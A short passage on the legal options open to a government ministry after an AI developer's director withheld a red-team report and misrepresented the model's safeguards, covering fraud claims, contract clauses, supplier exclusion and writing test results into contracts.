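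The ministry's best option is to sue for fraud or breach of contract. The developer might cite a clause in which the buyer agreed that it relied on nothing outside the written agreement, though such clauses rarely protect a seller that lied. The ministry would also have to put a value on its loss, which is difficult if nobody has misused the model, and it might have to reveal in court how it used the model. It may prefer to cancel the contract quietly and warn its allies. A government can also exclude a supplier from future work, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, though for a very different reason.

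If the director had written only "We believe our safeguards are robust", the ministry would have a weaker case, though the report the director had read and withheld would still help it. The ministry could have avoided much of this trouble by writing the test results into the contract, including the exact model version, the testers' names and the number of successful attacks. It would then have to prove only that the number was wrong, not what anyone at the company knew or believed.
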